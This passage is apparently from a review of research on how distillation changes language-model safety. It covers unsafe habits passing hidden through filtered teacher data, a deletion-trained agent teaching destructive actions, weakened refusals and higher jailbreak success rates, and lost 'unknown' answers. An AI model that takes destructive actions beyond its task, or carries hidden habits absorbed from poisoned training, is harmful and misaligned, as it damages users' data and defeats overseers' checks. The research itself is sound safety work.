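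Refusals changed too, but in no consistent direction. After training on the original teacher's answers, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 48.9% of SorryBench's harmful requests, up from 34.1%. The teacher complied with 29.1%, so training moved Qwen further from it. Granite's compliance fell from 32.7% to 24.6%.

The signal seems to lie partly in a few word choices. The two trained teachers would have picked different next tokens at about 2% of positions. Leaving those positions out of the loss cut the gap between their students from 23.5 to 9.5 points on Granite, while leaving out the same number of random positions did not reduce it. On Qwen2.5-7B the gap fell from 27.7 to 19.6 points, but this result is less certain because ordinary training with two other seeds gave gaps of 18.7 and 23.2. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the effect.

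On-policy distillation with reverse KL did not prevent it either, leaving gaps of 7.4 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 on Granite. These gaps are smaller than those from training on text, though the set-ups differed too much for a direct comparison.

The effect also depends on the pair of models. With teachers built from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the gap was 13.6 points on Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.3 on Granite.

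### When the form of the answers is enough

A change in the student's behaviour after distillation does not prove that it has learned the teacher's values. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama-3.1-8B agent to delete files and accounts, then had it write plans for safe tasks such as generating reports. They discarded every plan that mentioned deletion and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the remaining 64 to 245 plans.

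They compared this student with two controls. One learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a teacher trained on the deletion tasks with every destructive action replaced by a reversible one. The table shows how often (in percent) each student chose a destructive action first on ambiguous tasks, both when it had to commit to a plan at once and when it could look things up before acting.

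| Student | Destructive first: single plan | Destructive first: several turns | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Random harmless tasks | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Reversible actions | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Deletion | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

The first control had a harmless teacher, yet its student became far more likely to choose destruction in a single plan. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the form of the teachers' plans. The trained teachers wrote roughly 9 to 14 words with about one action per plan, while the original model wrote about 65 words with three or four actions. The students learned to act immediately, and sometimes the action was destructive. When they could investigate first, most of the increase in the controls disappeared, but the student of the deletion-trained teacher remained about 20 points above the controls.

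The size of the transferred habit is uncertain because the three training seeds gave rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% in the single-plan test. In nearly every test where the prompt explicitly forbade destruction, the students chose it at most 3% of the time.

Tang and Yen had a similar problem with an earlier design of their teachers, in which a control with the same format but no relevant content produced 59% to 68% of the shift in harm acceptance. Studies of refusal targets also need controls like this, such as Kim and Kim's "Thank you for asking!"

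### Refusals that transfer badly

Fine-tuning a student on a safer model's refusals can make the student less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, collected responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 safety prompts in ten languages. They fine-tuned three small models on these responses with cross-entropy, so the students learned from sampled text rather than from the teacher's probabilities.

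They tested the students on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages, and on school arithmetic. They also repeated the training with only o1-mini's simple refusals. All figures are percentages.

| Student | Unsafe: before | All responses | Simple refusals | GSM8K: before | All responses | Simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 61.5 |
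| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 92.1 | 87.5 | 87.7 |

All three students gave more unsafe responses after training on the full set, although Llama's increase was not statistically significant. Lowering the learning rate did not make the students safer overall. Zhang and colleagues estimate that only 57% of o1-mini's responses were simple refusals. Another third were careful answers to borderline prompts, such as role-play or questions about controversial history. A small model may learn from these to engage with harmful prompts without learning where the teacher would stop.

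The simple refusals, which were probably the more rigid target, made two of the students safer than they were originally. But arithmetic scores fell about as much as with the full set, so the simple refusals did not protect reasoning. Zhang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so it is unclear whether the simple refusals increased it. They also do not describe a benign anchor, which might have protected the arithmetic scores.

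Matching the teacher's probabilities would not necessarily have helped. Zhang and colleagues cite a concurrent study in which matching them reduced safety more than training on the teacher's text did.

A student can also lose its own refusals when the distillation data contain none. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger chat models into smaller ones from the same family, using ordinary instructions. The loss was half forward KL to the teacher and half cross-entropy on the data set's own answers. They formatted the prompts either as plain text or with the chat template, which adds special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

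The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, and includes ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers for comparison.

| Student and test | Before | Fine-tuning, chat template | Distillation, chat template | Distillation, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SorryBench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 27.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 14.3 |
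| Gemma-2-2B, SorryBench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SorryBench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 34.9 |

With the chat template, distillation was much worse than fine-tuning for Llama on HarmBench and somewhat worse for Gemma. The other differences were about 2 points or less. The template mattered more consistently than the loss, since every student was safer after distillation with plain text than with the chat template.

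On HarmBench, 39.8% of requests succeeded against Llama when both the teacher and the student used the chat template, up from 12.2% for the original model. The rate stayed close to the original when only the student used the template (13.4%) or only the teacher did (11.4%). These figures suggest that the increase comes more from the combination of the two templates than from the student's template alone, which Budathoki and colleagues conclude is the main cause.

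Distillation with the chat template also changed the refusal direction in the students' activations. Its cosine similarity to the original direction fell to between 0.53 and 0.75, compared with at least 0.97 after distillation with plain text. Refusals could still weaken when the direction barely changed. Llama's similarity was 0.97 after plain-text distillation, yet HarmBench attacks succeeded more than twice as often as before.

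### Lost answers of "unknown"

*What the Abstention Option Measures* (Rath, 2026) compares how distillation and ordinary fine-tuning affect a different kind of refusal. The BBQ test includes questions about people where the text gives no basis for an answer and the correct choice is "unknown". Rath trained small models on the same 51,760 Alpaca instructions, using either the data set's answers or a larger model's.

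The table shows how often an original answer of "unknown" changed to a stereotyped one after training. Rath subtracts from each figure the rate at which the same change occurs when the original model answers twice. A negative value means that the trained model made this change less often than the original model did on a second run. Ranges cover three training seeds.

| Student | Rate between two original runs (%) | Fine-tuning, excess (points) | Distillation, excess (points) |
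|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.3 | 3.0 to 6.4 | 5.8 to 8.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 14.5 | −6.6 to −2.9 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 27 | 10.0 to 11.0 | 9.7 to 15.7 |

Distillation preserved fewer of the original answers on the first three models. On Gemma, it scored 1.6 to 2.8 points below fine-tuning at every seed. OLMo's original answers were too unstable for a useful comparison. Rath describes the Alpaca answers as human-written, but Stanford's researchers originally generated that data set with an OpenAI model. The comparison may therefore be between two outside models rather than between human and machine text.

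The distillation in this table also used text. Rath also tested training on the teacher's probabilities, in single runs with matching vocabularies. On Gemma, the excess was lower with probabilities (0.4 points) than with text (5.8), partly because the model trained on probabilities chose "unknown" more often overall. On OLMo, it was higher with probabilities (19.7 points) than with text (9.9).

Another of Rath's experiments is much less favourable to rigid refusals. He added refusals to SmolLM2's fine-tuning data, each consisting only of the letter for the "unknown" option. When these made up 1% of the data, the model chose "Cannot be determined" on 63% of school science questions that had a correct answer. The rate was 14% before training and 3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Without that option, the model answered the same questions about as well as before. Pairing each refusal with a similar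 answerable question reduced the rate to 36% in fine-tuning but didn't reduce it in distillation, where it was 99%. Using a teacher's text for the rest of the data evidently doesn't make a rigid refusal harmless.

### A teacher that already knows the answer

Self-distillation avoids importing an outside model's habits, but the extra context given to the teacher can change how the teacher reasons. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave R1-Distill-7B mathematics problems with or without the full solution in its prompt. Including the solution cut the average response from about 13,000 tokens to about 1,900, and its count of words such as "wait" and "maybe" from 182 to 9.

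They then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct responses of one kind or the other. The table shows its accuracy in percent. AIME25 and AMC23 are two more sets of competition problems.

| Training | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Responses written without the solution | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Responses written with the solution | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

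The same model wrote both sets of responses, and all of them were correct, so neither their source nor wrong answers can explain the loss. Kim and colleagues argue that the student learned to sound confident without the information that justified the teacher's confidence, and so stopped checking its work and considering alternatives.

On-policy self-distillation caused a similar problem. When the teacher's context included the full solution, the model's score fell by about 40% on AIME24 and 15% on AMC23. The drop was smaller when the context included the solution without its reasoning. But in chemistry, the same method shortened responses and quickly improved performance. Kim and colleagues suggest that confident shortcuts work when training covers a narrow range of tasks but fail on varied or unfamiliar problems.

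The same thing could happen with refusals. If the teacher's prompt states that a request is harmful, the teacher does not have to work this out, but the student will have to. A student that copies the teacher's confidence may refuse without first checking whether the request is harmless. None of these mathematics experiments tested this.

Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, tried to separate what a teacher knows from how it behaves. In ordinary self-distillation, which they call attractive, the training signal for a token is

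log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

Suppose the student assigns "Wait" a probability of 0.20 and a teacher given the correct solution assigns it 0.05. The signal is −1.39, so training makes "Wait" less likely. Repulsive training reverses the sign, which makes "Wait" more likely.

In experiments that trained Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems with its thinking mode off, attraction shortened the responses and raised accuracy in training but not on other mathematics tests. Repulsion from a teacher that had seen an incorrect solution lengthened the responses and pushed the model back into its thinking mode. Accuracy rose sharply, but never above the original model's accuracy with thinking on, then collapsed as responses hit the length limit. On an anagram task, attraction shortened the responses and still improved test scores, so shorter reasoning is not always worse.

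Their remedy uses two teachers, one shown a correct solution and the other an incorrect one. The signal is

½ log(probability from first teacher / probability from second teacher).

If both teachers give "Wait" a probability of 0.05, the signal is zero, and their shared preference for confident answers has no effect. If one teacher gives a correct step a probability of 0.50 and the other gives it 0.10, the signal is 0.80. Using this signal improved test accuracy in all three settings tested, while responses became longer only gradually.

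The two teachers' habits did not cancel completely. On the anagram task, the model's reasoning grew from about 6,000 tokens to 12,800 when the example solutions included reasoning, but shrank to 1,200 when they did not. Baumann and colleagues' method could be applied to refusals by comparing a teacher told to refuse briefly with one told to comply briefly, which would mostly cancel the preference for short answers.

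### Teacher, context and existing behaviour

An outside teacher's side effects are hard to predict from how closely the teacher is related to the student. In Dang and colleagues' single-plan test, the deletion habit raised the rate of destructive choices by 34.3 points when teacher and student were both Llama 8B, by 9.3 points when the student was a Qwen model, and by only 7.1 points when both were Llama 3B. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) recommends adversarial safety tests after distillation even when the data look harmless, especially if the two models share a base architecture.

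In self-distillation, the extra context is the only initial difference between teacher and student. A developer can therefore look for side effects before training by comparing the teacher's responses with and without its instruction. The drop in words like "wait" was visible at that stage. OPSA chooses an instruction by its effect on harmful prompts, so it would miss such changes.

Distillation also helps less when the student already behaves well. Before training, Gemma-2-2B gave unsafe responses to 5.0% of MultiJail's prompts and its teacher, o1-mini, to 3.1%, so copying the teacher perfectly would have lowered Gemma's rate by less than 2 points. Most of the differences between the two models were unrelated to safety, and training on the full set of responses raised Gemma's unsafe rate by 16.6 points. Llama-3-8B had more room to improve, and training on simple refusals more than halved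 its unsafe responses. ASD leaves out attacked prompts that the student already refuses, which reduces unnecessary training but did not prevent over-refusal on Qwen.
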